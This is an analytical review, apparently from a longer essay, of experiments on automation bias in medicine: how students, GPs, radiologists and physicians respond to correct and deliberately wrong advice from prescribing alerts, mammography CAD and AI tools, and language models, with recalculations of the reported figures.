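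Each student completed three scenarios without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect ones. In the scenarios with correct alerts, the software warned only about the dangerous drug. In those with incorrect alerts, it failed to warn about the dangerous drug and falsely warned about a safe one. Students could open a standard drug reference at any point, including from the alert. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against the reference.

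One scenario in each set of three was simple, with three drugs to prescribe and three other facts about the patient. Another was equally simple, but the student was interrupted while viewing drug information and had to calculate a dose, which required keeping three facts in mind. The complex scenario had eight drugs and nine other facts.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
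| **Omission errors (prescribed the dangerous drug)** | | | |
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| **Commission errors (withheld the safe drug)** | | | |
| Simple | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

Incorrect software greatly increased both omission and commission errors, and neither complexity nor interruption significantly changed this effect. Compared with having no alerts, it raised omission errors by 33 percentage points in simple scenarios and 27 in complex ones, and commission errors by 66 and 52 points respectively.

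This is weak evidence that complexity has no effect. Without alerts, students missed nearly half of the dangerous drugs in both simple and complex scenarios, so the researchers suspected that the two levels were too similar. However, the students found the complex scenarios more mentally demanding. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect. By a rough calculation, complexity could have lowered omission errors when the software was incorrect by about 15 points or raised them by about 7.

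The interruption was also mild, because students had plenty of time to resume the task and their half-finished orders were still on the screen. A ward doctor who leaves to treat another patient may come back an hour later to a blank form.

In total, students made 320 errors without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with incorrect ones, including slips unrelated to the alerts. If q is the share of scenarios in which the software is correct, it breaks even when

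132q + 597(1 − q) = 320

which gives a q of about 0.60. Software that was right more often than that would have reduced the total number of errors. The threshold could be quite different in a hospital, where most orders contain no dangerous drug and an alert has fewer errors to prevent.

The students followed about two-thirds of the false alerts. By contrast, *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* cites a 2006 review in which practising prescribers overrode about half or more of their drug alerts. The students had not spent years dismissing false alarms, so their rate of commission errors is probably higher than that of experienced doctors.

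### How often the students checked

The program had logged every use of the drug reference. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used these logs to study verification, or checking advice against independent evidence before acting on it. They excluded the interrupted scenarios because the interruption had occurred while students were checking.

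| Drug and alert | Opened the drug's reference | Error rate if opened | Error rate if not opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug, software off | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Dangerous drug, correct alert | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Dangerous drug, alert missing | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Safe drug, false alert | 48.9% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

The error rates in the last two rows match by coincidence. Students checked the dangerous drug about a third as often when the software failed to flag it as when the software was off. They checked far more often after a false alert, probably because it named a particular drug and linked to the reference. The false alert may also have drawn their attention away from the dangerous drug, since both were in the same scenario.

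Students who opened the relevant reference made fewer errors when the software was wrong. Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that checking prevented errors, but the students chose whether to check, so those who did may have been more careful and made fewer errors anyway.

Even if checking fully explains the difference, the fall in checking accounts for less than half of the extra omission errors. Suppose that students with incorrect software had opened the reference as often as those without alerts, and that the error rates in the table stayed the same. Their omission rate would have been

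0.471 × 45.9% + 0.529 × 82.8% ≈ 65%

The actual rate was 77%, compared with 47% without alerts. Less frequent checking therefore explains about 12 of the 30 extra percentage points. Some of the rest may have come from students thinking less about the drugs. Without alerts, a student might recognise a dangerous drug from memory, without checking the reference. Students seem to have done this less often when they expected the software to warn them.

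When the software was wrong, nearly half of the students who opened the reference still made the error. Human factors researchers call this failure to notice the problem "looking but not seeing". Students may also have read too quickly. In scenarios where they opened any reference, they spent 34% of their time reading references when there were no alerts, 27% when the alerts were incorrect and 18% when the alerts were correct.

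Complexity reduced the share of time students spent reading from 34% to 20%. Complex scenarios took about twice as long, so by a rough calculation students read for about a minute in either case, or 18 seconds per drug in a simple scenario and eight in a complex one. Complexity therefore made checking more superficial, although it did not clearly increase errors.

### What hurry could change

Time pressure and case difficulty do not change a wrong alert, so they can increase over-reliance only by changing what the doctor does with the other evidence, such as whether they look for it, how carefully they read it and how much weight they give it. Studies of these effects should therefore examine how doctors verify alerts.

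The students had no time limit but rarely checked a drug that the software had not flagged, so a deadline could not have reduced this checking much further. They checked about half of the false alerts. If none of them had opened the reference, and all had made errors at the rate of those who did not open it, omission errors would have risen from 77% to 83% and commission errors from 65% to 83%. By this estimate, a deadline that stopped students from checking would increase commission errors more than omission errors, although it could also cause omission errors by leaving less time to think.

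The effort needed to reject advice may also matter. Students had to give a reason to override an alert, but only had to remove the drug to accept it. In a randomised experiment described in the International AI Safety Report, 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI and corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. This is one argument for designs that make checking easier.

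Mental overload is a less convincing explanation for the students' omission errors. An earlier analysis by Lyell's team found that students who made these errors had a lower mental load than those who did not, apparently because they put less effort into the task. It found no such difference for commission errors. Lyell and Coiera's review, which linked automation bias to advice that is hard to check, had suggested reducing mental load as a remedy. That might help an overwhelmed doctor, but a doctor who has left the checking to the software would not necessarily start doing it.

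### General practitioners who were unsure

In 2014, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published an experiment testing the effects of case difficulty, confidence and trust on practising doctors. Twenty-six British general practitioners (GPs) each wrote prescriptions for 20 fictional patients, half with moderately difficult cases and half with hard ones. After writing each prescription, they saw advice from a simulated program and could change their answer. The advice was right 70% of the time.

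The share of correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. The GPs changed 68 wrong prescriptions to right ones and 27 right ones to wrong ones. Those 27 negative consultations made up 5.2% of all 520 cases, but the advice was wrong in only 156 cases. If about half of the GPs' initial prescriptions in those 156 cases were correct, they abandoned roughly a third of the correct ones (27 of 79).

On the same assumption, they corrected about 38% (68 of 180) of their wrong prescriptions when the advice was right. Wrong advice therefore misled them almost as readily as right advice helped them, much as in the face-matching experiment by Hua's group.

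The GPs were less accurate and less confident on the hard cases than on the moderate ones. They also changed their answers somewhat more often on the hard cases, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The number of negative consultations did not differ significantly between the two. However, the GPs started with fewer correct answers on the hard cases, so a similar number of negative consultations could mean that they abandoned a larger share of their correct answers.

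Confidence was more clearly related to reliance. GPs who changed any answers rated their initial confidence on a six-point scale at an average of 3.76 for the prescriptions they changed and 4.5 for those they kept. This supports the idea that uncertain doctors rely more on software, although the changes include corrections as well as new mistakes.

GPs who trusted the simulated program changed more answers than those who distrusted it. But they rated their trust after the experiment, and some may have reported trusting the program because they had followed it so often. Their trust in decision support in general made no difference. More experienced GPs changed fewer answers. GPs who trusted the program and less experienced GPs also appeared to have more negative consultations, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.07 for both). With only 27 negative consultations, the experiment could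 easily have missed a real effect.

Goddard had also planned to test time pressure but dropped that part because too few GPs responded. A mailing company emailed 3,005 GPs, and only 119 opened the message. Neither prescribing experiment therefore provides direct evidence about time pressure.

### Prescribing with newer AI

The experiments by Lyell and Goddard predate medical software built on language models, which can make different mistakes from a rule-based program. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 responses from a program for African primary care. Reviewers found invented or inaccurate content in 50 of them (3.4%). In 14 of these, the program had misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. Checking a drug reference may not reveal such a mistake, because the advice can be correct for the wrong drug, so the doctor has to compare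 the response with the patient's notes.

AI can also help people catch medication errors. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested a language model on 91 prescribing errors across 16 specialties. A pharmacist working with the model was 61% accurate, better than either alone. For errors that could cause serious harm, the pair was 1.5 times as accurate as the pharmacist alone.

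Correct AI advice also helped pharmacists in a simulated dispensing task, according to *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. The pharmacists had to decide whether a filled prescription contained the right drug. Without AI, they rejected 81.2% of the wrong drugs. When an AI correctly advised rejection, they rejected 91.8%, or 96.1% if it also showed how certain it was. They could easily check the advice by comparing pictures of the filled drug and the correct one, as *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* explains.

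In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors prescribed fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure for simulated patients. Their initial doses varied widely even though they had the same information. After seeing an AI's suggestion, they changed the dose in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Some suggestions were unsafe, but doctors whose first dose was far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept those. However, an unusual dose is only a rough sign of uncertainty, since a doctor can confidently disagree with colleagues.

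*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed healthcare professionals, including 56 who regularly used generative AI, mostly for letters and discharge summaries. These users estimated that they checked 70% of the output line by line before adding it to a patient's record, and those who trusted the AI more checked less. Almost two-thirds had found at least one clinically relevant error. There is reason to treat such estimates cautiously, because even the students whose logs showed they had opened the right page often missed the problem.

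## Radiologists reading unclear images

Radiology is a good field for testing whether uncertainty increases automation bias, because even a specialist may be unable to tell from a mammogram whether a faint shadow is a tumour or ordinary breast tissue. In experiments with mammograms, radiologists often followed wrong advice. But in an experiment with chest X-rays, 227 radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight.

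### When the software marks nothing

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and the reader decides whether a marked area looks like cancer. In a British trial of one such program, R2 ImageChecker, 50 readers examined 180 cases, once with the program and once without. On average, the program made no significant difference to their accuracy.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), readers decided whether to recall each woman for more tests, both with and without CAD. About 28% of their decisions differed between the two readings. When readers were unsure about a healthy woman without CAD, they tended to move towards not recalling her with it. The researchers suspected that the absence of CAD marks had reassured them.

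That reassurance was correct, because the women were healthy. To study the program's failures, the researchers gave 20 of the trial's readers a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which CAD had missed. It had left nine of those 20 films unmarked and marked only the wrong places on the other 11. The readers recalled surprisingly few of the cancers, so the researchers asked 19 other people to read the same films without CAD.

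| Type of film | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

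CAD may not account for the whole gap, because the researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups. The group with CAD recalled fewer women of every type, including those whose cancers CAD had marked correctly, so those readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance explains the nine-point gap for correctly marked cancers, it would leave about 16 points of the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers unexplained. *The message matters* describes later experiments in which readers also missed more cancers when CAD failed to mark them than when they read without CAD.

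Readers could reasonably take some reassurance from an unmarked film. Suppose a program marks 90% of films with cancer and 70% of normal ones. A mark multiplies the odds of cancer by only about 1.3 (0.9/0.7), whereas the absence of marks cuts them to about a third (0.1/0.3). Readers can therefore learn more from an unmarked film than from a marked one.

How much an unmarked film should reassure radiologists depends on the program's error rates. If the program marked only 5% of normal films, the absence of marks would cut the odds of cancer to about a ninth of what they were. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists took the false alarm rate into account when the program found cancer but not when it found none.

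The readers in Alberdi's experiment had also learned what to expect from CAD on films where it performed better. Each set of 60 cases in the original trial included only one or two cancers that CAD had not marked, compared with nine in the new set. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had become more useful because fewer were distracting.

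When the software marks nothing on a film, the reader might make an omission error by searching it less thoroughly, or by noticing something ambiguous and dismissing it because it was not marked. Only the second depends on the reader being uncertain about what they have seen. Alberdi and colleagues believed that both had happened but could not separate them.

A 2026 eye-tracking study offers some evidence of reduced searching. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a test set of 60 mammograms in which the AI missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) for the missed cancers was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Readers also spent less time looking at the cancers the AI had missed. This could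 be a result of their decisions as well as a cause, because people look less at something they have already dismissed.

### Films that are hard for people and software

The British trial also let researchers compare easy films with hard ones. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured each reader's skill as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled, both without CAD.

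With computer-aided detection (CAD), the 44 less skilled readers' detection rate for the 45 easier cancers was 1.6 percentage points higher than without it. The six most skilled readers' rate for the 15 harder cancers was 14.5 points lower with CAD (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). CAD had seemed to make no difference on average because it improved detection for some combinations of reader and film and worsened it for others.

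CAD may have harmed the best readers less than it appeared to. The researchers picked those six because they did well without CAD, and readers picked that way have probably been a little lucky and will tend to do worse the next time. Without CAD, the six detected 40% of the harder cancers and the other readers 29%. If that advantage was pure luck, it would explain about 11 points of the 14.5-point drop in their detection rate with CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that luck had much influence, because readers' skill scores did not correlate significantly with the share of cancers they detected. But they chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where CAD appeared to help and harm, which tends to exaggerate differences.

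In the same analysis, CAD correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers (82%) but only four of the 15 harder ones (27%). Relying on software when in doubt is sensible if it does well on the cases that cause doubt, but this program did badly on them. A reader who judged it by its overall record would have trusted it too much on the films where help was most needed.

### Experience as a stand-in for certainty

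Modern AI programs can suggest how to classify a whole mammogram. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond when such a suggestion is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

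| Experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was correct. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily drawn towards a category that was too high, averaging 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

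The fall in inexperienced radiologists' accuracy, from about 80% with correct suggestions to 20% with wrong ones, overstates the harm done by wrong advice if the correct suggestions helped. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so nobody knows how they would have rated the same ones alone. If they would have been right half the time, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. Some of the mistakes would also have mattered little to a patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, treats BI-RADS categories 1 and 2 as equivalent because both mean the finding is benign.

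Experienced radiologists have more knowledge as well as more confidence, so the table does not establish that uncertainty increases over-reliance. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that the inexperienced radiologists were less confident in their ratings. But an expert may reject a wrong category because they can see that it is wrong, however sure they felt beforehand. A beginner who cannot see the mistake has no good reason to reject the suggestion, so following it is not over-reliance.

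A radiologist's uncertainty also varies from one image to the next, while their experience stays the same. Even an expert can be unsure about a dense breast, and a beginner can misread a simple image with confidence. To test the effect of uncertainty, researchers would have to show the same radiologists clear and unclear images with equally wrong advice, or record their confidence in each reading before showing them the advice. The experiments with face matching and general practitioners recorded confidence first, and found that people changed their answers more often when they were less sure.

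One small study suggests that knowledge is not the whole explanation. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers checked brain scans for weak, bulging arteries. The AI raised false alarms on some normal scans. Without AI, all three experience groups rated 60% to 63% of these scans as unremarkable. With the false alarm, the figure fell to 23% among inexperienced readers and 47% among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63% among the very experienced. The inexperienced readers could recognise normal scans about as well as the others, but often changed their minds when the AI flagged something. With only 30 ratings per group, though, one or two easily swayed readers could have produced much of the difference.

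### What the simulated AI does to the result

Dratsch's team chose which suggestions would be wrong, and those errors may differ from a real program's. A real program probably makes most of its mistakes on difficult images, as CAD did, and radiologists are also likely to misread those images. Errors planted on clear images should be easier to spot, so the experiment could have underestimated automation bias. It could also have overestimated it, because the ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system just before it became much less reliable.

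The figures in the table imply that inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% of the 40 test mammograms and very experienced ones on about 71%. The supposed AI was right on 70%, so inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying every suggestion. They followed most of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones.

If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had responded the same way, inexperienced radiologists would have been right about 77% of the time and very experienced ones about 80%. But they might have responded differently, because frequent mistakes can make people wary, and a radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions may be less prepared for a wrong one than someone who has seen ten.

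### Heatmaps beside wrong suggestions

In a 2026 study in *European Radiology*, Filippo Pesapane's group in Milan asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms alone, then with a real AI program, and finally with the AI and a heatmap, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced its recommendation. The readings were at least a month apart. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

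When the radiologists saw an altered recommendation before giving their own rating, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they gave their own rating first, they changed a correct rating towards the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). If they rated first in 600 of the 1,200 AI-assisted readings, these 61 negative consultations were about 10% of the 600, which is close to the rates in the older studies.

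Heatmaps reduced both problems, to rates of 17.8% when the recommendation came first and 17.2% when it came second. They made errors less persuasive in this experiment, although Pesapane has warned, about AI advice in general, that a confident algorithm can "make an error more persuasive". A heatmap that highlights ordinary tissue may show a radiologist that the recommendation has no good basis.

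The true benefit may be smaller than the difference between these percentages. The heatmaps always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had already used the AI once. The estimated effect was also weaker after adjusting for other differences, with an odds ratio of 0.56 that would reduce a rate of 36.1% to about 24%, not 17.8%. Other research on explanations is less encouraging. In an experiment publicised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), physicians who received wrong advice were right only about a quarter of the time with either of two kinds of explanation.

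Pesapane's results on experience agree with Dratsch's but are much weaker. The two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the altered recommendations that came first, and the two most experienced followed 30.0%. This difference of about seven cases out of 60 could easily be due to chance. With heatmaps, the gap nearly disappeared, and even the most experienced pair made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases.

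### Giving AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023; working paper, revised November 2025) examines how radiologists use an AI whose advice is usually good, whereas the experiments with planted errors show how they respond to bad advice. In the study, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays. They saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both.

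The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, but seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored them. The predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when they were uncertain and reduced it when they were confident. They also improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

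To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who updates beliefs correctly according to Bayes' theorem. In simplified form, their model is

odds after advice = odds before advice × Lʷ

Here L is the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more likely its output would be if the patient had the disease than if the patient did not. The weight, w, is how seriously the radiologist takes that evidence, and a weight of 1 counts it at full strength. A weight above 1 gives the AI too much influence, which the researchers call automation bias whether or not the radiologist checks its advice. They call a weight below 1 automation neglect.

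The radiologists showed automation neglect, meaning they gave the AI's predictions too little weight. This cannot explain why the AI sometimes made them less accurate, because people who underweight good evidence still move in the right direction. If the evidence justifies raising an estimate from 30% to 60%, raising it to 45% is an improvement.

The radiologists made a second mistake, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both came largely from the same X-ray. As a result, they could count the same evidence twice.

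Suppose that a disease affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray, recognises it as an old scar, and puts the chance of disease at 5%. The AI puts it at 50% because of the same shadow. If the AI's figure were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds of disease by nine, since it raises them from 1:9 to 1:1. The radiologist's estimate would then become

- with full weight (w = 1): odds of 9:19, or about 32%
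- with half weight (w = 0.5): odds of 3:19, or about 14%

The radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so the estimate should stay close to 5%. A radiologist who gives the AI half weight trusts it less than its accuracy seems to justify, but is still misled by it.

This also helps explain why advice harmed confident radiologists. A radiologist who is confident and right has little to gain from more evidence and can easily be misled by it, while an undecided one benefits from almost any advice that is usually right.

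Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases are best left either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Many more cases would suit a radiologist with AI if radiologists learned to combine the AI's predictions correctly with their own judgment. These conclusions depend on the researchers' standard for accuracy, which was the combined opinion of five experienced specialists because most chest diseases have no definitive test.

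### How both findings can be true

Dratsch and Pesapane studied how radiologists responded to wrong advice, whereas Agarwal's weight covers their responses to good and bad predictions together. A radiologist who moved halfway towards every suggestion would give too little weight to the good ones and too much to the bad ones. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists similarly followed most of the wrong suggestions but rejected a fifth of the right ones.

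The form of the advice may also matter. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single category, which they could copy, while Agarwal's saw a probability and gave one of their own, so they could compromise. A radiologist who half believes an AI might move from 20% to 40% on a probability scale, but has to choose a single category for a mammogram.

The studies seem to disagree more seriously about uncertainty. AI helped unsure radiologists in Agarwal's experiment, whereas CAD failed on most of the mammograms that readers found hardest. This may be because radiologists can be unsure for different reasons. If a radiologist lacks experience with a disease that the software recognises well, relying on the software is sensible. If the image is unclear, the software may do no better than the radiologist, and its advice deserves less weight than usual.

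A radiologist cannot easily tell which of these applies unless the software indicates when it is unsure. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammogram program that reports how reliable its own reading is. The program's reported sensitivity of 93% does not show whether radiologists follow fewer of its mistakes.

In ordinary screening, the harm from wrong advice must also be weighed against the benefit of right advice. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers, and readers' detection rate for those cancers is 32 percentage points lower when they use it, as in the eye-tracking study. This lowers their overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. To offset this, their detection rate for the cancers the AI does find would need to rise by at least 3.6 points.

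A large Swedish trial, MASAI, suggests that AI can achieve a gain of that size. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two people. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. If AI made readers careless overall, more cancers would come to light between screening rounds, but these were no more frequent with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). Readers may still have missed some cancers because the AI did not flag them, but if so, the additional cancers they found outnumbered the ones they missed for this reason.

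## Physicians given wrong AI advice on diagnosis and treatment

A radiologist who doubts a program's advice can look at the image again, but a physician treating a rare disease with an unproven drug may have only patients' outcomes to check the advice against. In two recent studies, many physicians followed wrong AI advice when they had little information to judge it by. It is harder to say whether they should have rejected the advice, especially now that some AI systems diagnose difficult cases far more accurately than most doctors.

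### A false label and an unproven drug

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two online experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. Participants imagined treating a rare, fictitious disease with a drug still under development. For each of 60 patients, shown one at a time, they saw only the name of the disease and a label, supposedly from an AI, that classed the patient as highly sensitive or less sensitive to the drug. They chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

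The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment (105 participants), 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two percentages. In the second (118 participants), 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
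|---|---|---|---|
| **Working drug** | | | |
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Useless drug** | | | |
| Patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the labels led physicians to treat about ten fewer of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive than of the 30 labelled highly sensitive. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, about five more patients in the less sensitive group stayed ill.

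The physicians' prescribing also made the labels look right. At the average rates of treatment, about 65% of the patients labelled highly sensitive would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others, but only because more of them got the drug. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

Each physician had less evidence about the labels than Vinas and colleagues imply when they conclude that physicians struggled to learn from it. In the first experiment, a physician who prescribed at the average rates left only three of the highly sensitive patients untreated, far too few to show how many would have recovered anyway. By a rough calculation, that physician's results would have left the difference in the drug's effect between the two groups uncertain by more than 50 percentage points either way. The ratings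 differed by only 18.5 points, so a physician who initially believed the labels had no strong reason to abandon them.

The second experiment offers clearer evidence of a mistake. A physician who pooled all 60 patients could have estimated the drug's effect to within about 23 points either way, and the average ratings were far outside that range. However, the AI may not have caused this mistake, because no group treated patients without labels. Earlier research found that people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The physicians may also have rated the drug by the share of treated patients who recovered. That share was about 70% in both experiments, close to their ratings for the highly sensitive group. But they rated the drug about 20 points lower for the less sensitive group, where the same share recovered, so the labels still influenced their judgement.

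A physician could have learned more by withholding the drug from some of the highly sensitive patients. That harms no one in a simulation, but a doctor who believes a drug works has good reason not to withhold it from real patients. A wrong label can go uncorrected for a long time because the people who trust it don't collect the evidence against it.

It is also unclear how much the physicians were responding to AI in particular, since they might have followed the same labels from a laboratory or a treatment guideline. The same researchers had found a similar pattern in 2025 among members of the public, with labels that they did not explicitly attribute to an AI. In the first experiment with physicians, neither attitudes to AI nor the perceived reliability of this system had a significant effect on prescribing.

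All the physicians faced the same unfamiliar disease, so the experiments cannot show whether uncertainty made them rely more on the labels. Repeating the experiments with a familiar disease could test that. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been appropriate for physicians who knew nothing about the disease and probably assumed that someone had validated the system.

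### Errors that continue without the AI

In an earlier set of experiments, reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked students and online volunteers to diagnose another fictitious disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and participants had to say which colour was more common, which they could judge for themselves. Some participants saw an AI's answer above the picture. It was right for 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong for all ten that had a particular 40/60 mix of colours.

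These ten pictures were not especially hard. In the first experiment, students without the AI misjudged an average of 0.69 of them, while students with it misjudged 2.21. The next two experiments also tested people after the AI had been switched off:

| Group | Error rate on the 40/60 pictures, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, AI then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment, no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
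| Third experiment, AI then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment, no AI then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making the same mistakes as the AI after they stopped using it. They may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or may have learned a wrong rule from the AI's answers. The third experiment favours the second explanation, because errors barely fell even though the screen clearly showed that the AI was off. Doing the task alone first did not protect people either. Four-fifths of participants in that experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes.

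The second phase also included five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 58% of these pictures in the direction of its earlier mistakes, while people who had not used it did so for 43%. In the third experiment, the figures were 74% and 53%.

The AI's past mistakes did not consistently influence answers more on ambiguous pictures than on clear ones, so the results don't support the idea that uncertainty strengthens an AI's influence. In the second experiment, previous use of the AI shifted answers by about 15 percentage points on the ambiguous pictures and 13 on the clear ones. In the third, the shifts were about 21 and 26 points. However, these shifts reflect habits left over from using the AI, and people might respond differently to advice still on the screen.

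The second phase came straight after the first and had only 25 or 40 pictures, so the experiments do not show that the errors last for days or months. A specialist who has seen thousands of real tissue samples is also less likely to learn a wrong rule from an AI than a student who has practised on a dozen pictures. The risk is greater for trainees, and for any doctor who first encounters a new disease or drug while using AI software.

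### Planted errors in a language model's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences. The trial recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from written cases, or about 12 minutes each. They could consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o, along with conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

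| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 22 | 22 | |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

Reviewers assigned the reasoning score without knowing which advice the physician had received. The score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

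The 14-point average difference understates the effect on the flawed cases. If physicians in the two groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the difference on the three flawed cases was 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, those who consulted it scored about 40 points lower on each flawed case.

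*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), the summary of a talk, describes the 14-point fall as relative to "unassisted physicians". But the comparison group had correct advice from ChatGPT, which probably helped them. The 28-point gap therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice, and the trial cannot separate the two.

Even so, the gap helps to show when such a program would be worth using. Let b be the number of points that right advice adds to a physician's score compared with no advice. Wrong advice then costs 28 − b points. If a share e of the advice is wrong, the average effect of having the program is

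b(1 − e) − (28 − b)e = b − 28e

Half of the advice in the trial was wrong. At that rate, correct advice would have to add more than 14 points for the program to help on balance. If only 5% of the advice were wrong, 1.4 points would be enough. This assumes that physicians respond to each piece of advice the same way however often the program is wrong.

The trial provides good evidence that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have been trained, but it cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. It also did not compare clear cases with unclear ones, or short deadlines with long ones.

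### When the AI is much better than the doctor

A doctor who follows wrong advice from a much more accurate AI is less likely to be over-relying on it, because the doctor may have had no way to tell the advice was wrong. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard simulated cases, the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

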